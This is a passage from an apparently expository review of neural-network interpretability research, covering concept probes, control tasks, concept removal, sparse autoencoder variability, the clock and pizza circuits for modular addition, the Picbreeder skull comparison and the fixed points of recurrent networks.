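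They also used concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The number and value of the pieces became important first, between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, followed later by king safety, threats and piece mobility. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted the network's estimate were close to those beginners learn, such as a rook being worth more than a knight.

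A second training run produced the same concepts in much the same order, but this doesn't show that they are forced. Both runs used the same architecture and training method, and the researchers didn't intervene on the concepts to test whether the network used them. The design of the rest of the program also affects what the network has to represent. AlphaZero's network has to account for a queen that is about to be captured, because its search can stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish extends its search through a series of captures, so its evaluation formula doesn't have to. White could take Black's queen in all 12 of the positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score in White's favour.

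The runs differed more in their choice of openings. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move attacks a knight with a bishop, and Black has two popular replies. The table shows the probabilities that four trained networks assigned to these replies before any search.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

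McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. This is a tie like the one in the middle of the three-cell room, and the random seed seems to have settled it. The preference is clearly contingent, even though it is strong in each network.

### Which of these networks have a world model?

The answer depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg start from a world W, such as a game, and a function α that produces the network's input from it, such as the list of moves. Let f₁ be the part of the network that turns this input into internal activity. The activity contains a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activity to M, such that

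φ(w) = g( f₁( α(w) ) ) for every state w of the world.

In Othello, φ gives the board and g is a probe. The definition is useful only if it requires both functions to be simple, since otherwise almost any activity would count as containing a model of something. In practice, the equation needs to hold only approximately.

Three further conditions rule out uninteresting cases. The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function can compute it from the input, and *emergent* if no such function can compute it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output.

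Othello-GPT, trained on random games, meets all of these criteria except completeness. A linear probe can read the board from the network's activations, and interventions show that the network uses this representation. The world model is emergent because the legal moves alone don't reveal the board. It is also learned, except for whether each square is empty, which depends only on whether someone has played there and so can be read from the moves by a linear function. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that the network also uses brittle heuristics, so its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

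The evidence for the others is less complete. Some of AlphaZero's concepts count as learned, because probes predict them more accurately from the network's activations than from its input. Stockfish's overall score is a doubtful example of an emergent model, because AlphaZero outputs a similar evaluation. Nobody has shown that any of these concepts is causal. In most of the chess transformers, the board encoded in the last layer appears to fail the causal condition. The orbit experiment doesn't test the definition, because it examined what the network learned from further training rather than what its activations encoded.

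In the taxi model trained on random walks, a linear probe finds the current intersection 99 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in an untrained network. By the definition, the trained model therefore probably has a learned, emergent model of where the taxi is. But the definition does not require it to represent where each turn leads. A world model in the strict sense must do this too, and the trained model's routes imply streets that could not exist.

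## Probes that find concepts the task does not need

Othello-GPT encodes squares that don't affect the next legal moves, but encoding them might still be useful because they may matter later in the game. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested a clearer case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on data in which a property of the sentences could not help with the task, then probed for that property.

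### A tense that never changes

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each network had an *encoder*, which turned a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier that compared the two lists. In ordinary data, verb tense might give a clue to the answer. Ravichander and colleagues therefore made a control dataset of about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense gave no clue. For comparison, they trained other encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

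They then froze the encoders and trained a small neural network as a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. They repeated the experiment with a dataset in which every subject was singular. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either property.

| Encoder | Tense: ordinary data | Tense: control data | Subject number: ordinary data | Subject number: control data |
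|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.9% |

The probes did almost as well on encoders whose task did not require the property. The control was imperfect because the automatic tense labels agreed with existing labels for only 89 per cent of sentences, so some present-tense pairs probably remained.

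A second, artificial task avoids this problem. The sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string implied another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c, which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The network learned the task perfectly, yet a probe could tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether a string contained a c. The researchers also trained encoders with a penalty for letting a second classifier detect the c. At every penalty strength they tried, a newly trained classifier still detected it more than 94 per cent of the time.

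### Where the information comes from

The encoder receives the whole sentence, and ordinary training does not penalise it for passing on more than the task needs. Limiting the encoder's size can discourage this. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the artificial encoder's size from 10 to 600 units, the small encoders did the task as well as the large ones, but probes detected the c in them less reliably.

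Untrained networks can also preserve information about their inputs, as the recurrent networks did on the gambling tasks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded the value of one input from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

A probe can also find concepts left over from earlier training. The sentence encoders started with word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues instead used random vectors and the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense for the simplest encoder fell from 84 to 60 per cent, so most of what the probe had found came from the word vectors. With random vectors, the probe again scored the same, 61 per cent, whether or not tense could help with the task.

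Finally, the probe itself learns, so a powerful one may compute a property that the network never did.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn. Suppose a probe has to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label from the same 45 and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a 12. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help, so the probe has to memorise the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

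On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer mainly helped the probe memorise the control task. Cutting it to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points.

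Selectivity can also show a difference between a trained and an untrained network that accuracy barely shows. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent when Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. Selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the random network preserved each word's identity, from which a probe can often guess the part of speech, while the trained layer made the part of speech available in some other way.

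*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on a control task. The task's labels are random, but they depend on the identity of the word, which is easier to read from some layers than others. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe and the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. However, an encoder can encode tense without needing it, and a control task can't detect that.

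A successful probe may also have found a different concept from the one it is named after. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and define N the same way for the food. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N gives every review that praises the service at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5. It therefore identifies the reviews that praise the service perfectly, yet its score also depends on whether they praise the food.

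Klein found the same thing in probes of real language models. The probes were trained on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time. For one model's most accurate probes, which were all about equally accurate, rewriting only the comments on food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Training the probes on reviews without this correlation greatly reduced the effect. The first set of probes therefore measured a mixture of food and service, so they do not show that the model must represent service.

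### Removing a concept

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the network's activity, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activity. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

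Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy at the last layer was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

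A probe could find the start of a phrase quite reliably, but removing this information did no harm, whereas removing information about parts of speech did a lot of harm. The last row is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the method deleted 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on it. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about properties in general, but phrase starts show that a probe can read a property well even when BERT barely relies on it. In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random removal, so BERT may still make some use of phrases.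 Removing phrase starts from the middle layers lowered accuracy more than removing them from the last layer.

Many researchers use a quicker version of this test, deleting only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can be badly misleading. Jiang adapted a pretrained model to read a string of zeros and ones and report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far was odd. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe could still read the answer from the model. Accuracy fell by only 0.02 per cent, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model didn't need that information.

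This happens because a network can store the same thing more than once. If its activity is (y, y) and the probe reads the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, y), which still contains y. The network may carry on using the second copy, or it may fail because it only used the first. On a task that involved counting open brackets, deleting one direction reduced a small transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the count perfectly. When Jiang deleted every direction that a linear probe could use, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, compared with less than 3 per cent for random deletions of the same size.

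A probe's weights also do not identify which parts of a network's activity the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. The components of activity most closely aligned with the probe's direction often did not affect the model's answers. Choosing components by both alignment and how active they were changed the model's behaviour almost three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

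### Equal performance, unequal shares

Even when a network needs two concepts equally, much more of its activity may represent one than the other. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Each network had to report the value of one digit and, separately, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks did both perfectly on new lists.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a layer represents each fact by predicting the layer's activity from that fact alone and calculating how much of the variation this explained. In the layer just before the output, the single digit explained more than 50 per cent of the variation and the odd-or-even fact only about 5 per cent. The task required both facts to be linearly readable from this layer, because the last step only takes weighted sums of its activity, but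 it did not determine how much of the variation each fact explained.

The shares depended partly on the order of learning. Networks normally learn the single digit almost at once and the sum much later. When the researchers had a network learn the sum first and then added the single digit, the gap between the shares narrowed. The trained networks gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference in their activity came from how they were trained.

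The single digit still had the larger share, partly because there are more ways to compute a complicated fact than a simple one. Suppose a network has to detect that exactly one of X and Y is true. It can first work out whether at least one is true and whether both are, or it can look separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". Each method needs intermediate concepts that the other doesn't. In networks that had learned the sum first, the gap disappeared when the researchers counted all activity related to the four digits in the sum.

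A fact that was true in a tenth of the training examples took up less of a network's activity than an equally simple fact that was true in half of them. In transformers that reported several facts in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more. Some image networks represented colour more strongly than shape, while others, with connections that skip over layers, did the opposite on the same images.

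A concept with a small share can still be important, but it is easy to miss. Changing a network's activity could reverse its answer about the sum without affecting its answer about the single digit, and this took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the single digit did. Graphs of activity usually keep only the two directions in which it varies most, and for these networks such a graph showed only the single digit. Networks trained on both facts looked much like networks trained only on the easy one, while networks trained only on the hard one did not look much like each other.

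### When the tool depends on chance

Researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of. To search more widely, many use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activity by adding up a few *features* from a long list that it also learns. They then interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

The list of features an autoencoder finds depends on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one list with its closest partner in the other, and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each list, only 30 per cent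 were shared. For a much smaller model and shorter lists, the figure was 42 per cent. When they compared nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one, including some with clear meanings. An older type of autoencoder produced more stable lists.

The language model was the same every time, so this is not evidence that its concepts are contingent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined what was changing, using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the layer's activity each time, but the autoencoders divided that region up differently. Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter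 as many stable ones.

Two autoencoders trained on the same language model can share only 30 per cent of their features, so an equally low overlap between models trained from different seeds would not show that the models have mostly different concepts. A meaningful description of a feature also doesn't prove that the model learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that standard automatic interpretability scores fail to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights.

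Whole explanations can be ambiguous in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small trained networks for parts that perfectly reproduced the whole network's behaviour. It found many such parts in the same network, and several valid interpretations of each.

### What a probe can establish

A task may require a concept even if a probe fails to find it in a competent network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones. In work on Othello, a probe that had failed succeeded once the labels were changed. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way could use a concept at every step, yet no simple probe could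 find it. The method is too slow for most purposes, so trained networks are unlikely to work like this, but a theorem about all competent systems has to cover that possibility.

A more powerful probe reduces this risk, but its success is weaker evidence about what the network computes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method in which researchers match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm, then alter the activity and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They prove that if the matching can be any function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they achieved a perfect match with language models whose weights were still random.

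The right probe depends on the claim. To show that a network lacks a concept, a researcher needs a probe powerful enough to find it in any format the network could use, and has to search every layer and position where it could be. The probe should be simple if the claim is that the network has put the concept in a convenient form.

A successful probe doesn't show that a task needs the concept, as the encoders with an unchanging tense demonstrate. A clean removal test shows that one network uses the concept, but another might do the task without it, like the corridor robot that always sends C.

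Differences between networks that perform equally well establish contingency only for whatever differs, and only if they are larger than the differences the tool produces on a single network. The sum of four digits took up a different share of activity in networks that learned it first than in networks that learned it alongside the single digit, so its share is contingent. All of the networks could still output the sum, so the experiment gives no reason to think that distinguishing between sums is contingent.

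## Same answers, different inner workings: modular addition and a drawn skull

Some of the closest comparisons between equally good networks use *modular addition*. The network receives two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are few enough possible inputs that researchers can check a network on all of them, and they can often work out how it gets its answers.

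### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got these pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed success, called *grokking*, needed some form of regularisation in these experiments, such as a penalty on large weights. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would meet a standard that covered those pairs, but not one that covered all 12,769.

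The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With modulus p, the number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the *frequency*. The network computes the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score

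cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc,

which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

For example, take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with a frequency of 1. Each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The formulas give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum. These are the coordinates of 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The table shows the scores of all seven possible answers at each frequency.

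| Frequency | Answer 1 | Answers 0 and 2 | Answers 3 and 6 | Answers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| All three added | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to find the right answer, but some wrong answers score fairly close to it. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

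The network that added modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from its activity, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than with nothing removed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds a similar method in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

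### Why no frequency is special

The first three rows of the table contain the same four scores in different orders, because the task has a symmetry. If you double every number modulo 7, different numbers stay different and every correct sum stays correct. For instance, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. So you could take a network that adds modulo 7 and make a new one, giving each number *a* the input weights the old network used for 2*a*, and each answer *c* the output weights it used for 2*c*. The new network would add just as well, but it would use frequency 2 wherever the old one used frequency 1. With a prime modulus, multiplying by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other.

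The new network has the same weights in different places, so a penalty on large weights is the same for both. If the starting weights and training pairs are random, their relabelled versions are as likely as the originals. Every frequency therefore has the same chance of ending up in the trained network, and the random draws in each run determine which ones do.

This argument doesn't show that every combination of frequencies works equally well. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, since k and 113 − k give mirror-image circles, so there are about 3.8 million sets of five. Relabelling connects each set with only 55 others, and some sets may separate the answers better than others.

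Suppose a relabelling leaves the task unchanged but turns one perfect system into another. If the class of systems includes both, the task can't force any feature that only one of them has. For example, reflecting the room with an exit at each end leaves the room unchanged, but it turns an agent that groups the middle cell with the left end into one that groups it with the right.

A feature that stays the same under every relabelling may still be optional. For example, a table of all 12,769 sums would give every answer correctly without using a circle. But every system that adds correctly must distinguish all 113 values of each input, because changing only one of the two numbers always changes the answer. It can treat two pairs of numbers alike if they have the same sum.

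The symmetry also holds only if the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as a quantity or a string of digits. And if the modulus isn't prime, some multiplications send different numbers to the same result. For example, multiplying by 11 modulo 66 sends both 0 and 6 to 0. Relabelling then can't turn a frequency that shares a factor with 66 into one that doesn't, so the task can favour one kind over the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with it.

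### Clock and pizza

Networks that add correctly can also differ in ways that relabelling doesn't explain. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the *clock* and describes another, the *pizza*. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles.

Modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at an angle of 205.7 degrees. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum, and their midpoint is at 25.7 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line. Its score for an answer c is

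|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For sums that equal 1 modulo 7, this distance is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. So a pizza network gives less confident answers when the two numbers are far apart on its circle. If they are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and the network can't determine the sum. On a 12-hour clock, this happens with both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, even though the sums differ.

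Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A pizza network trained modulo 59 got 33 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91 per cent with three.

A clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to every sum but assign different probabilities to the possible answers. The theorem that networks with identical output probabilities have linearly related last layers therefore doesn't apply to them.

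The architecture strongly influences which method a network learns. The clock method multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input, from not at all to fully. One-layer networks mostly learned the pizza when this dependence was weak and the clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp change. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of dependence. Some networks near the boundary may have used both methods, on different circles.

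Even the circular arrangement is contingent. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that added perfectly passed a strict test for it, and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is a *group*, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two elements of a group and proposed that the networks use a general version of the clock.

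It is possible to assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices combines the elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by adding up the diagonal entries of

ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. When c is the correct answer, the three matrices cancel out and the score is highest. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), twice the clock's.

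Each finite group has a limited number of basic matrix assignments, such as the frequencies in modular addition. One network trained on rearrangements of five objects used two of these assignments. The simpler one gives each rearrangement the number 1 if it takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other gives each rearrangement a four-by-four matrix. Together they explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs.

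Across random seeds and training settings, networks differed in which assignments they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues call this *weak universality*, meaning that networks share a family of solutions but which members any one network learns is somewhat arbitrary. The symmetry argument doesn't fully explain this variation, because no relabelling of the rearrangements can turn a single number into a four-by-four matrix. The assignments carry different amounts of information, but more than one selection of them is good enough.

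*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a rival account, in which networks rely on blocks of group elements called cosets. For example, all the rearrangements that put the first object in third place form a coset. Knowing enough of the cosets a rearrangement belongs to is sufficient to identify it. According to McCracken and colleagues, this work studied networks trained under the same conditions and refuted the claim that the matrix method is universal. The dispute is about how to describe the same kind of network, so it isn't evidence that the networks differ.

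### One algorithm or many?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset accounts are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

A prime modulus can't be broken into smaller ones like this, so they define an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. Modulo 7, a circle with frequency 2 has the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so 4, 1 and 5 form an approximate coset. Suppose one neuron responds when the answer is 4, 1 or 5, and another, with frequency 1, responds when it is 0, 1 or 2. If both respond, the answer must be 1.

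The evidence comes from transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Nearly every first-layer neuron followed a wave with a single frequency. After relabelling, neurons from clock, pizza and simpler networks looked alike. Replacing the neurons with idealised waves usually preserved the networks' accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, six random frequencies give the correct answer a lead over every other of at least a tenth of its own score, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough for the same result. But the theorem doesn't determine how many frequencies a network will use. One frequency can give correct answers, and networks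 with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs learn all the possible frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

Whether these networks have "the same" insides depends on how abstractly you describe them.

| Description | How it varies among networks that add correctly |
|---|---|
| Values of each input that the network distinguishes | No variation: all of them |
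| Use of approximate cosets | Present in all the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Clock or pizza | Depends on attention and width |
| Particular frequencies | Vary from run to run when the modulus is prime |

Only the first row describes something every correct adder must have. The second row describes a feature that is common among trained networks but that a lookup table would lack. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm, so finding a shared algorithm doesn't contradict finding different circuits.

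The more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. You can predict which sums a network will answer with the least confidence if you know that it uses the pizza algorithm and which frequencies it uses, but not if you know only that it uses approximate cosets. The claim of universality also goes beyond the evidence so far. McCracken and colleagues studied modular addition, relied on earlier work for rearrangements, and conjectured that the result extends to other groups.

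### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clock and the pizza are both tidy methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks with the same output, only one of which was tidy inside. The tidy one came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the site produced altered copies to choose from next. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as input and gave the pixel's colour as output. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, at some resolution.

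Kumar and colleagues took a network that people had bred to draw a skull and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a randomly initialized network with the same architecture to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

A neuron's activity at every pixel also forms a picture, so the researchers could see what each neuron did. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the output.

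They call the first kind of organisation a *unified factored representation*, which computes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. A *fractured entangled representation* computes the same regularity in separate pieces and mixes unrelated features.

To test the difference, they changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In a bred network that drew an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing single weights in the trained skull network distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent on observed data but differing under intervention.

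Both networks give mirror-image pixels nearly the same colour, so both largely ignore the difference between left and right by the time they produce an output. The bred network starts ignoring it early, so its later layers can process the two halves together. The task doesn't force a network to ignore the difference before the last step.

The organisation matters if the network has to learn something else. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checked what happened to the rest. Unified networks forgot much less of it than fractured ones, as long as the variation suited their organisation and the changes were small enough. A competent learner may therefore need more structure than a network that only has to draw one picture.

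But even requiring a unified representation wouldn't determine its structure. Lehman and Stanley describe a network that learns |x| between −1 and 1. It could represent the function as a single V with an adjustable slope or as a repeating triangle wave with an adjustable frequency. Both fit the data perfectly but would make different variations easy to learn.

### How much one skull can show

The trained network might be well organised in a way that isn't visible in single neurons or weights. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by redrawing its activity along the directions in which it varied most, but the result looked only slightly tidier. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still became distorted. A simple change of coordinates is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though these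 tests don't rule out every other way of describing the network.

The paper also analyses only three pictures and shows hand-picked weight changes, although the researchers published the full set. More importantly, Picbreeder's visitors could keep breeding a picture only if small changes to its network produced something they liked. This favoured networks that do well on the single-weight test, while gradient descent rewarded only an accurate copy. The comparison is therefore good evidence that drawing the skull doesn't force a unified representation, but weaker evidence that gradient descent causes a fractured one. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce given pictures without human choices, and it produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target may matter more than the training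 method.

Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks under other conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. Symmetric features became clearer, especially at a depth that varied by picture. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect. The researchers scored each network by the share of its weights that could change while an AI model still recognised the object. This measure of organisation is imperfect because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture.

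Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead trained a second network to compress the first one's activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular internal patterns than an ordinary network, though their outputs were almost the same. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. When the method was combined with a penalty on large weights, the transformer typically generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with the penalty alone.

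The skull result is hard to extend to large language models. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single procedure for counting objects. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned a single procedure or just covered more of the separate cases, and its answers alone don't show which.

The skull network's task was also unusual because it saw every pixel of the picture during training, so it never had to handle a new one. The network that added modulo 113 had to get most pairs right without having seen them, so memorizing its training pairs would not have been enough. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained to draw many skulls might come to represent their symmetry, but they did not try it. Studies of recurrent networks have tested the related idea that harder tasks leave fewer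 solutions.

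## Recurrent networks: whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and so the more alike those systems will be. They call this the *contravariance principle*. It would help explain why networks trained only to recognise objects come to resemble parts of the visual system. Yamins and Aran Nayebi have since proved theorems based on the idea.

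Part of the principle is true by definition. Here, task A counts as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B, so there can't be more of them. But a smaller set can be more spread out. If three solutions lie at 0, 5 and 10 on some scale and a harder task rules out the middle one, the average distance between solutions rises from 6.7 to 10. Whether harder tasks make competent systems more alike is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what one compares. Much of the evidence comes from recurrent networks trained on small laboratory tasks.

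### The same fixed points in different shapes

A recurrent network with a constant input often settles into a state that no longer changes, called a *fixed point*. The network returns to a stable fixed point after a small push, but some small pushes send it away from an unstable one.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the function a unit applies to its summed input), three sizes, four penalties on large weights and 30 random seeds.

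In one task, the three-bit flip-flop, each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must continuously output the latest pulse from each, which gives eight possible combinations. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube, and unstable ones between them that routed its activity from corner to corner.

To compare these arrangements, the researchers nudged each network away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting map of routes, which they call the *topology*, was very similar across architectures and activation functions. But the networks clustered by architecture and activation function when compared on *geometry*, measured by how well a linear map could line up two networks' activity. In another task, trained networks with one activation function were on average more like untrained networks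 with the same function than like trained networks with the other. Such a measure can therefore reflect a network's design more than what it has learned.

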